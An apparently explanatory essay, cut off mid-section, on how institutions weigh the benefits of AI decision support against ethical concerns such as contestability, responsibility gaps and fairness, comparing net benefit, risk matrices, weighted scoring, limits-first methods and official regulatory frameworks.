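A decision is contestable if the person it affects can learn the reasons for it, dispute them before someone who can change it, and get it changed if the reasons are wrong. Even a very accurate system needs to allow this. Suppose a welfare agency's software accuses 1,000 families of fraud and is right about 990 of them. The other ten can clear their names only if they know what they are supposed to have done. The software's accuracy makes their position worse, because an official who knows about it will be inclined to disbelieve them.

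*AI in Public Decision-Making* (De Fine Licht and Folland, 2025) describes two similar cases in the Netherlands, on a much larger scale and with far less accurate suspicions. In the first, the government used a system called SyRI to link data from several agencies and look for signs of welfare fraud, and it kept the indicators and models secret. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to privacy. In the second, the childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and some faced financial ruin. The models were opaque in this case too, and families lacked ways to appeal.

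Courts do not always insist on full disclosure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man sentenced in Wisconsin argued that he couldn't challenge his risk score because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check the information that went into the score, and that judges must not let such a score determine a sentence. A defendant in his position can correct a wrong number of past arrests, but can't dispute how much weight the formula gives them.

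Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that people can also lose control of a decision while appearing to make it themselves. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used the word "opting" for a choice that changes the people who make it, is hard to reverse and leaves them aware of the life they gave up. She contrasted it with drifting, in which people commit themselves through small steps without noticing. Ji claims that AI advice can make drifting look like opting. A person accepts the option at the top of a list but has no real capacity to understand, contest or revise the terms of the ranking.

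A doctor might show a man with slow-growing prostate cancer three treatments ranked by expected survival. He picks the top one and signs the consent form. Even if the survival estimates are accurate, the ranking has already put length of life ahead of continence and sexual function, and he might have ordered these priorities differently if asked.

Ji makes two criticisms of existing safeguards that apply to critical decisions. First, researchers who study human oversight mostly ask whether the doctor or judge exercises good judgement, and neglect whether the patient or defendant can question and reshape the decision. Second, researchers who study "recourse" work out what people would have to change to get a different result, such as earning more to qualify for a loan, but take the system's goal as given. Ji wants advisers to be honest about what a prediction cannot settle and to fit their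 guidance to people's circumstances. Ji also wants institutions to record the assumptions behind their advice and to offer a second chance when a recommended path fails.

The argument is philosophical, and Ji doesn't measure how often the illusion occurs. The main examples are of people planning their own lives, such as a security guard in Guangdong whose chatbot invented a publishing contract for his poems. Doctors without AI rank treatments too, and Ji accepts that outside influence on such choices is unavoidable. The argument still needs evidence that AI narrows people's choices more than human advisers do. For patients, at least, the remedy is easy, since a doctor can ask what they care about before showing them a ranking.

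### Who answers for a mistake

A responsibility gap exists when a machine contributes to a harm that someone should answer for, but nobody had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Makers and operators normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither could foresee, so Matthias thought it unfair to blame them.

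Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon commits a war crime, its programmers may have been unable to foresee the act, the commander didn't choose the target, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

AI advice seems to avoid the problem, because a person makes the decision. In *Reliability or ethics*, Söffker and Shyshova (2025) set out the case for giving humans the last word, which is that only humans can weigh moral considerations and only humans can be accountable. They then raise the objection that the human may be less reliable than the AI. In a study they describe, AI alone did best at recognising objects in road traffic under time pressure. People working alone had an average error probability of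 15% when they had six or eight seconds and 20% when they had five. If a less reliable human has the last word mainly so that someone can take responsibility, other people suffer additional accidents as a result.

The arrangement may also put the blame on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame even though a control room light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

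High accuracy can make a moral crumple zone worse. Suppose software for reading head scans is right 99.9% of the time, and a doctor has a few seconds to approve each result, a limit she had no say in. If she approves a wrong result, the hospital can say she should have checked. If she overrides a correct one, it can say she ignored a system that is almost never wrong.

Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), treat autonomous weapons like other engineered products, for which society sets a tolerable rate of failure. The people who built or used a product badly are to blame if it fails more often than that, but if it stays within a reasonable tolerance, a particular death may be nobody's fault, as with many ordinary accidents. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021)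 that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. Söffker and Shyshova add that people shape an AI system at every stage, from conception and training onwards, so they greatly influence even a fully automated decision.

For AI advice, these replies seem largely right. Some manager chose the software, accepted its rate of misses and decided how many scans the doctor must approve in an hour, and that manager can answer for those choices. But the replies show only that somebody is responsible, not that a hospital or a court will identify the manager when the doctor's signature is on the order. Unclear responsibility is therefore mainly a fault in how institutions organise themselves. The benefits of AI don't excuse leaving it unfixed, because naming the responsible people in advance would not make the software less accurate.

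### A sentencing tool that gives no reasons

A concern is a cost if enough benefit could justify accepting it, and an ethical limit if no amount could. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the benefit growing while the concern stays the same. If the advice eventually becomes acceptable, the concern is a cost, however serious. By this test, loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI is mostly a cost, because the harm comes from the mistakes they will make later, and enough better decisions could outweigh those mistakes.

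Suppose courts in one state sentence 10,000 people a year, of whom 3,000 later commit another crime. A new tool recommends a sentence for each person, and when judges follow its recommendations, only 2,700 reoffend. But nobody, including the developer, can say why it recommends six years for one burglar and two for another.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied the real use of risk scores in sentencing and found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Judges did change their sentences in response to the scores, but they departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims besides reducing risk. An earlier version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) simulated what would have happened if judges had always complied, and found that racial disparities might have grown slightly and that people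 under 23 would have gone to prison more often relative to older defendants.

Even if the tool did prevent reoffending by 300 people a year, many who would accept an unexplained diagnosis would object to an unexplained sentence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. De Fine Licht and Folland cite three conditions, from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, that can make it permissible to harm someone: the person deserves it, it is necessary to prevent a greater harm, or the person gives informed consent. A patient can consent to advice that nobody can explain. The burglar has not consented to his sentence, and without reasons nobody can show that he deserves four years more than the other man. That leaves only the prevention of greater harm, and the argument for a limit denies that this is enough:

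1. A court that imprisons someone uses force against him and declares that he deserves it.
2. It may do this only if it can give him reasons that he is able to examine and dispute.
3. The tool provides no such reasons, so a judge who sets the length of a sentence by following it has none to give for that length.
4. Preventing crimes against other people does not supply the missing reasons.
5. Therefore no reduction in reoffending, however large, makes such a sentence permissible.

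A defender of the tool could object to the third premise by arguing that the judge does have a reason, which is that following the tool prevents crime. But this is a reason for having the tool, and it would be the same for every defendant. It doesn't explain why this man gets six years, and he can't dispute it by pointing to anything about himself or his crime.

The second premise is more open to compromise. A judge could first set the longest sentence the crime deserves, for reasons she can state, and then use the tool only to shorten it. A man who gets out early has little to complain about. The man beside him, who committed the same crime and serves the full term, may still want to know why the tool didn't help him. The gap that Albright found between Black and white defendants came from lenient recommendations, so restricting a tool to leniency does not make the question go away. (Whether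 either man also has a right to a human decision is a separate matter.)

The main objection to a limit is that it sacrifices real people to a principle. Nobody can name the victims in advance, but after a year without the tool they will be identifiable people, some of them perhaps injured. A court that refused the tool would have to tell them that it could have prevented the crime and chose not to. The critic asks why, if sentencing one person without giving reasons is so bad, it is not worse to let hundreds of people become victims.

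Defenders of the limit answer that the court itself locks up the defendant and publicly declares that he deserves it, whereas somebody else commits the crimes against the victims. The court owes victims protection, but only by permissible means. Otherwise it could also imprison innocent people whenever that would prevent enough crime. The court can still pursue the goal of preventing crime, since the limit rules out only one method. If an explainable tool would stop 280 people from reoffending instead of 300, respecting the limit means that 20 more people reoffend.

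This answer is persuasive if 20 people reoffend as a result, and still fairly persuasive if 300 do. It is much harder to accept if refusing an unexplained recommendation would lead to thousands of deaths.

### Limits that give way

Threshold deontology, an intermediate view for such cases, treats a concern as a limit unless respecting it would lead to a sufficiently terrible outcome. On this view, a court could hold that no ordinary reduction in crime justifies sentencing someone without giving reasons, but still allow brief detention based on an unexplained warning that someone is about to release a deadly virus.

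A threshold like this can lead to different decisions than a very high cost would, because small benefits can add up to outweigh a cost. If sentencing people without giving reasons were only a cost, saving ten minutes per hearing would outweigh it after enough hearings. A defender of the threshold can say that saved minutes never count towards it, however many there are, and that only harms of comparable gravity do.

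The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objected in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any threshold for suspending a limit is arbitrary. If 1,000 deaths are enough, it is strange that 999 are not, and the same problem arises with any other number. This doesn't refute the view, since many sensible rules have arbitrary boundaries, including the age of adulthood. But it does give institutions a reason to set the threshold in advance, because almost any benefit can seem large enough during an emergency.

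De Fine Licht and Folland offer a procedure for public agencies whose values conflict. The agency first asks what each value is for. Some values are derivative, meaning they matter because they serve other values. Accuracy, for instance, may matter because it prevents harm. When two derivative values conflict, the agency can often decide by asking which option better serves the values behind them. Fundamental values, such as legality and accountability, don't rest on other values, so the agency can't resolve conflicts between them this way.

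The agency then eliminates options in three steps. First, it drops any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none (dominance). Second, where a word such as "fairness" is vague, it drops any option that does worse than another on every reasonable reading of it (supervaluationism). Third, it drops any option that another clearly beats and keeps the rest, even if it can't rank them (maximality). If the remaining options still differ on fundamental values, the people affected deliberate and then vote, under rules that require published reasons and a way to appeal.

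In one example, a city has to allocate scarce public housing. It can choose between a highly accurate model that uses social media data, a slightly less accurate model that uses only data people have agreed to share, a transparent points system, and the existing queue. The city first rules out the queue, because another option dominates it. It then rules out the most accurate model, because that model breaks an ethical limit, a rule against using data without consent. Finally, it deliberates between the two remaining options. This three-step procedure can help an agency respect its ethical limits, but the agency has to decide for itself which concerns are limits.

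Under the framework, a benefit counts for less than an equally large harm, and some requirements can't be weighed against benefits at all. An agency may not deploy a system that fails any of the criteria, and the system must fully meet those on legality, fairness and the possibility of appeal. De Fine Licht and Folland judge that SyRI and the system behind the childcare scandal would both have failed. The sentencing tool would probably fail too, even if it reduced crime, because a defendant can't seriously appeal a recommendation that nobody can explain.

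The fairness requirement is less strict than it looks, because an agency must state in advance how large a disparity between groups it will tolerate but can choose the figure itself. An agency that expects large benefits from a system could choose a high figure. It would then be treating unequal error as a cost to weigh against those benefits, even though it called it a limit.

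## Methods for weighing benefit against harm

An institution that has estimated the benefit of AI advice and listed the concerns about it must then combine the two into a decision. Net benefit and weighted scoring do this by adding and subtracting, while a risk matrix sorts harms into categories. The limits-first method rules out some options before any calculation.

### Net benefit

Net benefit counts the sick people a test finds and subtracts the healthy people it wrongly flags, after scaling the false alarms by how much each one matters. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced it because the usual measures of accuracy ignore clinical consequences. The formula is:

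*net benefit = true positives/n − false positives/n × p/(1 − p)*

Here n is the number of people tested and p is the lowest risk at which one would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. Of every five men at 20% risk, one has cancer and four don't, so he must think one missed cancer is as bad as four unnecessary biopsies. With p at 20%, p/(1 − p) is 1/4, so the formula counts each unnecessary biopsy as a quarter of a cancer found.

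Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, set out the general case. Let *a* be the value of treating someone who is ill, *b* of treating someone who is healthy, *c* of leaving an ill person untreated and *d* of leaving a healthy person untreated. Treatment gains *a − c* if the person is ill and loses *d − b* if not. At the threshold the two balance:

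*p × (a − c) = (1 − p) × (d − b)*

This means nobody has to put a figure on all four outcomes, because p already implies the ratio between the gain and the loss. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, call this ratio an exchange rate and suggest finding it by asking, for example, how many patients a doctor would send for biopsy to find one cancer. A doctor who answers "ten" accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer, which puts p at 10%. Since doctors give different answers, researchers usually calculate net benefit over a range of p and plot it as a decision curve. They include the policies of treating everybody and treating nobody for comparison, because a test is only worth using if it beats both.

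### An AI stethoscope in 1,000 patients

The American stethoscope study that Hinze described, of 357 patients aged 50 or over, is a good test case because the AI missed fewer cases than family doctors with an ordinary stethoscope but raised more false alarms. *Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 92.3% for the AI and 46.2% for the doctors, and a specificity of 86.9% for the AI and 95.6% for the doctors.

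If 5% of 1,000 such patients have valve disease, the AI would find about 23 more cases than the doctors and raise about 83 more false alarms, or 3.6 for each additional case. The AI is therefore better only if a missed case is more than 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a p below about 22%. The AI would refer about 106 more people in total, and about 22% of that increase would be people with the disease, so the additional referrals are worthwhile for anyone willing to refer a patient at a lower risk than that.

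The next table gives the net benefit of each policy per 1,000 patients. A net benefit of 32 means the policy is worth as much as finding 32 cases with no false alarms.

| p | One missed case is as bad as | Doctor | AI | Refer everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 false alarms | 21 | 40 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 false alarms | 18 | 32 | −56 |
| 20% | 4 false alarms | 13 | 15 | −188 |
| 30% | 2.3 false alarms | 5 | −7 | −357 |

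Which row applies depends on what a false alarm leads to. According to a news release from the European Society of Cardiology (2026), flagged patients go on to an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The scan is painless, so many doctors would accept far more than four unnecessary scans to find one case of serious valve disease. But if the waiting list is long, each unnecessary scan delays somebody else's, and the right p could be much higher.

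The answer also depends on how common the disease is:

| Prevalence | Additional cases found | Additional false alarms | False alarms per additional case | AI is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | 85 | 9.2 | 10% |
| 3.6% | 17 | 84 | 5.0 | 17% |
| 5% | 23 | 83 | 3.6 | 22% |
| 10% | 46 | 78 | 1.7 | 37% |

In the study, 13 of the 357 patients (3.6%) had the disease. An earlier version, *Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled Digital Stethoscope Significantly Improves Point-of-Care Screening*, gives the prevalence as one in ten among adults over 65. The device could therefore be a good purchase for a practice with mostly elderly patients but a doubtful one for a practice that mostly sees students.

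Thirteen cases is a very small sample for estimating sensitivity. If the AI had found one fewer case and the doctors one more, the break-even figure at 5% prevalence would be 5.4 false alarms per case instead of 3.6. The study also compared the AI's reading alone with the doctor's reading alone. Evaluating AI advice would require applying the formula to the referrals doctors make after seeing the AI's result.

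### When the total hides who loses

Net benefit does not measure whether patients can contest a decision or who is accountable for a mistake. If errors are more common in some groups of patients than in others, net benefit reflects only their effect on the total.

Wang and colleagues show that the total can mislead even someone who cares only about totals. In their example, half the people in each of two groups of 100,000 have a disease. Doctors can treat everybody, or treat only those whom a model flags. The threshold is 6.25% in both groups, so an unnecessary treatment counts as a fifteenth of a case found. But treatment adds 60 points to a sick person's quality of life in group 1 and only 45 in group 2, while an unnecessary treatment costs 4 points in group 1 and 3 in group 2. These are the effects of switching from treating everybody to using the model (rounded):

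| | Additional missed cases | Unnecessary treatments avoided | Change in net benefit, in cases found | Change in quality of life, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5,000 | 49,000 | −1,733 | −104,000 |
| Group 2 | 1,000 | 49,000 | +2,267 | +102,000 |
| Both | 6,000 | 98,000 | +533 | −2,000 |

Net benefit counts each case found as one unit, although a case found in group 1 is worth a third more than one found in group 2. It therefore favours the model, while total quality of life favours treating everybody by a tiny margin. The separate results for each group are more useful than either total. They suggest treating everybody in group 1 and using the model in group 2, which is better than applying either policy to both groups. Wang and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit for each subgroup and taking opposite results as a warning.

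Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, go further and include how badly off each group was to begin with:

*subgroup net benefit = 1 − share of the group who would develop the disease + effectiveness of treatment × net benefit*

They applied this method to a model that refers people at high risk of type 2 diabetes to a diet and exercise programme, using records of 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a research database. With no programme, the white group scored 9,801 per 10,000 and the Asian group 9,380. The model raised these scores to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap by 48. Referring a random 5% of people narrowed the gap by 25, but only by making both groups worse off. A hospital concerned only with equality would count that as progress, which is why critics of strict equality complain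 of "levelling down". Leaving ethnicity out of the model lowered the Asian group's score by 32 points because the model then underestimated their risk.

When resources are short, helping the worst-off group can make the overall result worse. In a second example, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues supposed that a lung cancer programme could scan only 3% of people. Lowering the threshold for the most deprived fifth of people improved that group's score by up to 4.2 points per 10,000 and reduced the overall score by at most 0.8. Many people would think that trade-off worthwhile, but the formula can't determine whether it is.

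### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. An assessor rates each possible harm on both, often from 1 to 5, and multiplies:

*risk score = likelihood rating × severity rating*

A risk matrix places harms with high scores in red boxes and those with low scores in green ones. A committee can complete one in an afternoon without any data, which probably explains much of the method's popularity.

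Assessors can enter ethical concerns in the matrix as additional harms, such as "misses more cases in one ethnic group". This works less well for a wrong that is certain to happen. If a sentencing tool never gives reasons, every defendant is affected, so the likelihood rating is always the maximum and the overall rating depends only on how severe the assessor thinks the wrong is. The matrix also leaves out benefit, so a hospital can't tell from the risk ratings alone whether it should use the software.

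Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, made the more basic objection that a matrix can give the smaller risk the higher rating. Suppose a hospital rates harms in tenfold bands. A harm's likelihood is rated 2 if it affects 1 to 10 patients per 1,000, and 3 if it affects 10 to 100. Its severity is rated 3 if each affected patient loses 100 to 1,000 days of healthy life.

| Harm | Cases per 1,000 patients | Days lost per case | Ratings | Risk score | Expected days lost |
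|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bleed | 9 | 900 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 8,100 |
| Delayed stroke treatment | 11 | 110 | 3 and 3 | 9 | 1,210 |

The hospital would deal with delayed stroke treatment first, although missed bleeds do almost seven times as much damage. Adding the ratings suits tenfold bands better than multiplying them, but it gives 5 for missed bleeds and 6 for delayed treatment, which is the same wrong order. This happens because eleven cases fall in a higher band than nine, while 900 days and 110 days fall in the same band. Cox calls the grouping of such different values range compression, and estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

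Cox found that risk matrices can be worse than choosing at random when frequent harms are mild and rare harms are severe. One example is a grid that rates likelihood and severity as "low" or "high", divided at the midpoint of scales from 0 to 1, for hazards whose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low on both, while one with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is rated high on likelihood and therefore ranks as worse. But the expected harm, likelihood times severity, is 0.14 for the first and 0.035 for the second. The grid gets every such comparison between these two boxes wrong, whereas a coin toss would get half of them right. AI advice often has this pattern of harms, with many false alarms that each waste a few minutes and rare misses that kill.

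Better design can reduce some of these faults. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* presents a matrix whose boxes grow with the risk, a shape the UK used in its 2020 National Risk Register. People who used this matrix got 11 of 18 questions about comparing risks right. That is an improvement in how people read a matrix, but hardly a reason to rely on one for a close decision. A matrix is more defensible as a way to make a committee list what could go wrong before it estimates the important harms as cases per 1,000.

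Ranking harms or remedies can mislead even when the scores are accurate. Cox (2009) points out in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that working down a priority list may not produce the best set of safeguards if their effects are correlated. Say a second reader would catch 60 of every 100 missed bleeds, a repeat scan 55 and better training 30. A hospital that can afford two would pick the second reader and the repeat scan. But if those two catch mostly the same bleeds and training catches different ones, the hospital would do better to choose the second reader and training.

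### Weighted scores

Multi-criteria scoring puts performance and ethical concerns in the same sum. Assessors score each option on each criterion, decide what share of the total each criterion deserves, and add up:

*total = weight 1 × score 1 + weight 2 × score 2 + …*

Imagine a welfare agency that wants help choosing which claims to investigate for fraud. It can use a simple points system, a model that gives its main reasons, or a more accurate model that gives none. Its assessors score each out of 10 and try two sets of weights for performance, fairness and contestability:

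| Option | Performance | Fairness | Contestability | Total at 70/15/15 | Total at 40/30/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points system | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.45 | 6.9 |
| Model with reasons | 9 | 5 | 3 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Model without reasons | 10 | 6 | 0 | 7.9 | 5.8 |

The two sets of weights rank the options in opposite orders. If fairness and contestability get equal weight, the model without reasons beats the points system once performance gets more than about 53% of the total weight. An official who wanted that model could get it chosen by arguing for a performance weight of 55%, and few people at the meeting would notice that this had decided the result.

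The weights also have no meaning until assessors define the scales. If a performance score of 10 stands for catching every fraudulent claim and 0 for catching none, the gap between 9 and 6 is 30 percentage points. If 10 stands for catching 85% and 0 for catching 80%, the same gap is only 1.5 percentage points, and a weight of 70% on performance would be hard to justify. When setting weights, assessors should therefore compare how much it matters to go from the bottom to the top of each scale.

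The method is attractive because it shows fairness and contestability alongside accuracy, but it treats both as things that can be traded for accuracy. When accuracy is weighted at 70% and fairness and contestability at 15% each, the top-ranked model scores zero for contestability.

### Fuzzy scores for ethical risks

Assessors often find it hard to say whether a risk to someone's autonomy is 4 or 5 out of 10. *ff4ERA* (2025), a framework from computer scientists in Italy, uses fuzzy logic to deal with this. In ordinary logic a patient's condition is either severe or not. In fuzzy logic a condition rated 8 out of 10 can count as "high" to a degree of 0.6. The framework gives each ethical risk a score:

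*ethical risk score = risk level × certainty × weight*

In the worked example, a care robot's patient refuses her medicine. The robot could insist, call a carer or leave her alone. To find the level of physical risk, the framework applies rules such as "if severity, blood pressure or temperature is high, then the risk of physical harm is high" to partly true inputs and converts the result into a percentage, here 78%. To find the certainty, it multiplies how strongly the experts believe the inputs by how far they trust the rule, here 0.79 × 0.8, or about 0.63. The weights come from comparing risks in pairs. The example assumes a single expert, who considers physical harm moderately more important than a violation of autonomy and strongly more important than a loss of trust.

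| Ethical risk | Risk level | Certainty | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 78 | 0.632 | 0.573 | 28.25 |
| Violation of autonomy | 25 | 0.648 | 0.282 | 4.57 |
| Loss of trust | 65 | 0.525 | 0.145 | 4.95 |

Physical harm scores by far the highest, which suggests that the robot should give priority to getting the patient her medicine. But the published ranking wrongly places trust above autonomy because of small arithmetic errors in the weights. The corrected weights are about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, which give autonomy a score of 4.3 and trust 3.7. The decimals make the results look precise, so readers are less likely to suspect such errors.

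Multiplying by certainty causes a deeper problem, because a risk's score falls when people know less about it. If the certainty about physical harm fell from 0.63 to 0.1, perhaps because a sensor was faulty, its score would drop to about 4.5 and it would become the least urgent of the three risks, although the harm itself might be as bad as before. For autonomy, the certainty measures how sure the experts are that the risk is *low*, so the score rises as they become surer that there is little to worry about. *ff4ERA* shows every step, so a critic can find such problems. But its rules and weights are still people's opinions, and because it produces a weighted score, a large enough concern about health can outweigh any concern about autonomy.

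### Limits first

The alternative is to treat some ethical concerns as rules that an option must satisfy before anyone scores it. In symbols, the institution maximises benefit B over the options x that satisfy every limit:

*maximise B(x), subject to x breaching no ethical limit*

The institution lists its limits and tests every option against them, including the option of carrying on as before. It discards the options that fail and compares the rest by net benefit, weighted scores or some other method. If every option fails, it redesigns one or adopts none of them.

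For the welfare agency, the limit might be that anyone accused of fraud must be able to learn why and dispute it. This rules out the model without reasons. At 70/15/15, the agency then chooses the model with reasons, which scores 7.5 to the points system's 6.45. When all three options are compared and fairness and contestability get equal weight, one of the other two always beats the model with reasons. The agency should publish how much fraud the excluded model would have caught that the model with reasons misses, since this is what the agency gives up by setting the limit.

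According to *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, developers can train a model under a constraint that reduces the difference in missed cases between groups. This may lower overall accuracy or help some minorities more than others, so the review recommends that developers document the trade-off and give clinical reasons for it.

The method's main weakness is that it depends entirely on which limits are listed. A limit can be so broad that it excludes useful software, or so narrow that it excludes nothing. With a numerical limit, a small difference in a measured result can also decide whether a system is rejected. Suppose a hospital rejects any system whose sensitivity for a minority is more than 5 percentage points below its sensitivity for everyone else. If its test includes only 100 minority patients with the disease, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error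 of about 8 points either way. A system that is equally sensitive for both groups could easily fail, and one with a real gap of 10 points could pass. The hospital needs a larger test, or a rule for whether an uncertain result counts for or against the system.

Limits-first is still the best of these methods for a decision that raises a concern no benefit can outweigh, because the others can't represent such a concern. The institution also needs the other methods to weigh most concerns, which a large enough benefit can outweigh.

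### Who sets the weights

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests labelling the axis that shows p, the threshold probability, as "preference". Whose preference it is depends on the decision. For a biopsy, it can be the patient's own, and a doctor can ask him. A screening programme needs one threshold for everybody, which a software company may already have chosen. In a risk matrix, the equivalent choice is where each band begins and ends, and the people affected are unlikely ever to see it.

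Cardiologists, patients and managers don't always have to agree on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case of valve disease. If their answers range from 5 to 50, they should all prefer the AI stethoscope at 5% prevalence, where the break-even figure is 3.6. At 2% prevalence the break-even figure is 9.2, which falls inside their range, so they may prefer different options. An institution can work out the break-even figure before the meeting to see whether it needs to resolve the disagreement. If it does, the people who will bear the errors should take part, and the institution should fix the weights before it knows which product would come out ahead.

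Agreement is harder when the benefits and harms fall on different people. A patient might accept the risk of an unnecessary heart scan because the same AI could catch her disease early. A defendant has no such reason to accept detention. If a judge detains people whose risk of a new crime is at least 20%, the net benefit calculation treats preventing one crime as equal to detaining four people who would not have committed one. Potential victims may find that ratio reasonable, but they can't accept it on the defendants' behalf. Reporting prevented crimes and unnecessary detentions separately at least keeps the benefit to potential victims from hiding the harm to defendants.

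### Harm that is uncertain or can't be undone

All these calculations need estimates of harm, which for new software may be little better than guesses. Cox notes that nobody can objectively rate the severity of a harm whose consequences are uncertain. A software fault might delay a patient by ten minutes or kill her, but an assessor has to give it a single severity rating. Using the average hides the possibility of disaster, and almost everything would be ruled out if assessors used the worst case.

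It helps to ask what the institution could learn by waiting, and whether it could change its mind. Consider software that has an 80% chance of preventing 10 deaths a year in a hospital group, and a 20% chance of containing a hidden fault that causes 30. On average it prevents 2 deaths a year, so a simple calculation favours using it. Over ten years, the group has these choices:

| Policy | Expected deaths prevented over ten years |
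|---|---|
| Use it everywhere and never withdraw it | 20 |
| Use it everywhere and withdraw it after a year if it is faulty | 74 |
| Test it for a year, then use it only if it is sound | 72 |

The figures are based on the assumptions that a year is long enough to reveal the fault and that the test is too small to affect the totals. Starting at once is then slightly better than testing first, provided the group can actually withdraw the software. If it has dismissed the staff who did the work before, or nobody is counting the deaths, it may be following the first policy while believing it is following the second.

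The small advantage of starting at once also depends on treating a death the software causes as no worse than one it fails to prevent. In the first year, the group could expect the software to prevent 8 deaths and cause 6. Someone who thinks causing a death is even one and a half times as bad as failing to prevent one should choose the test.

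## What official risk frameworks require

Few institutions can weigh the benefits and harms of AI advice however they like, because regulators and standards bodies have written frameworks for doing so. ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing medical device risks. The EU AI Act is a law that applies to companies and public bodies. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, and M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), binds US federal agencies. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary.

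The five differ on whether benefit can make up for harm, how ethical concerns enter the assessment, and what a human must do as the risk rises:

| Framework | Can benefit offset harm? | How do ethical concerns enter? | What human role follows from the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Yes, once further risk reduction is impracticable | Only as harm to health, property or the environment | None fixed |
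| EU AI Act | The test of acceptable risk doesn't mention benefit | As risks to fundamental rights, plus outright bans | Someone able to override or stop a high-risk system |
| Canadian directive | No, benefit doesn't lower the impact level | As points in a questionnaire, plus duties such as explanation | A human makes the final decision at levels III and IV |
| NIST framework | Yes, if the organisation thinks so | As qualities such as fairness and privacy, which may conflict | The organisation defines it |
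| OMB M-25-21 | An official can accept the remaining risk | As effects on rights and privacy, plus a route of appeal | Oversight suited to the use |

None of them tells an institution how to calculate the trade-off, so it still needs a method such as net benefit.

### Medical devices

A manufacturer that follows ISO 14971 first writes down how much risk it will accept. It then lists the device's hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm from each, and reduces the risks that are too high. The standard ranks safer design as the first choice for reducing risk, followed by protective measures such as an alarm, and then safety information and training. The remaining risk is called the residual risk.

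A manufacturer may weigh benefit against the risk from a single hazard only if the residual risk is still above the manufacturer's limit and no further reduction is practicable. Suppose a company makes software that looks for bleeding in head scans. It has decided to accept one serious injury from a missed bleed per 10,000 scans, but after every practicable improvement it still expects two. The company may then gather evidence on whether the benefits outweigh this risk. If a good trial shows that doctors with the software prevent eight more serious injuries per 10,000 scans than doctors without it, the company has a strong case. Without such evidence, the risk remains unacceptable, and the company must change the software or narrow its intended use. After assessing the individual hazards, the company also weighs all the residual risks together against the benefits.

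The manufacturer sets the limit, which is the weak point. If the company had decided at the start to accept three injuries per 10,000 scans, it would not have needed to justify this hazard separately. EU medical device law is stricter because it requires manufacturers to reduce every risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

ISO 14971 doesn't require a human to approve anything, but it ranks safeguards, and an instruction telling doctors to check every result belongs to the lowest-ranked kind, safety information. A manufacturer that could fix a fault in the software should therefore do so rather than rely on doctors to catch it.

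Ethical concerns count under ISO 14971 only if they lead to a kind of harm it covers. If the software misses more bleeds in one ethnic group, that is a health risk like any other. A patient who can't find out why a hospital sent her home has suffered no harm under the standard unless she is also injured. A 2023 guide from American and British standards bodies on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning adds biased data and excessive trust as causes of harm but keeps the same definition of harm.

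### The EU AI Act's three duties

Article 9 of the AI Act sets out a similar procedure for high-risk AI. The text in force since July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires a provider (usually the developer) to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them, again by design first and by information and training last. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable".

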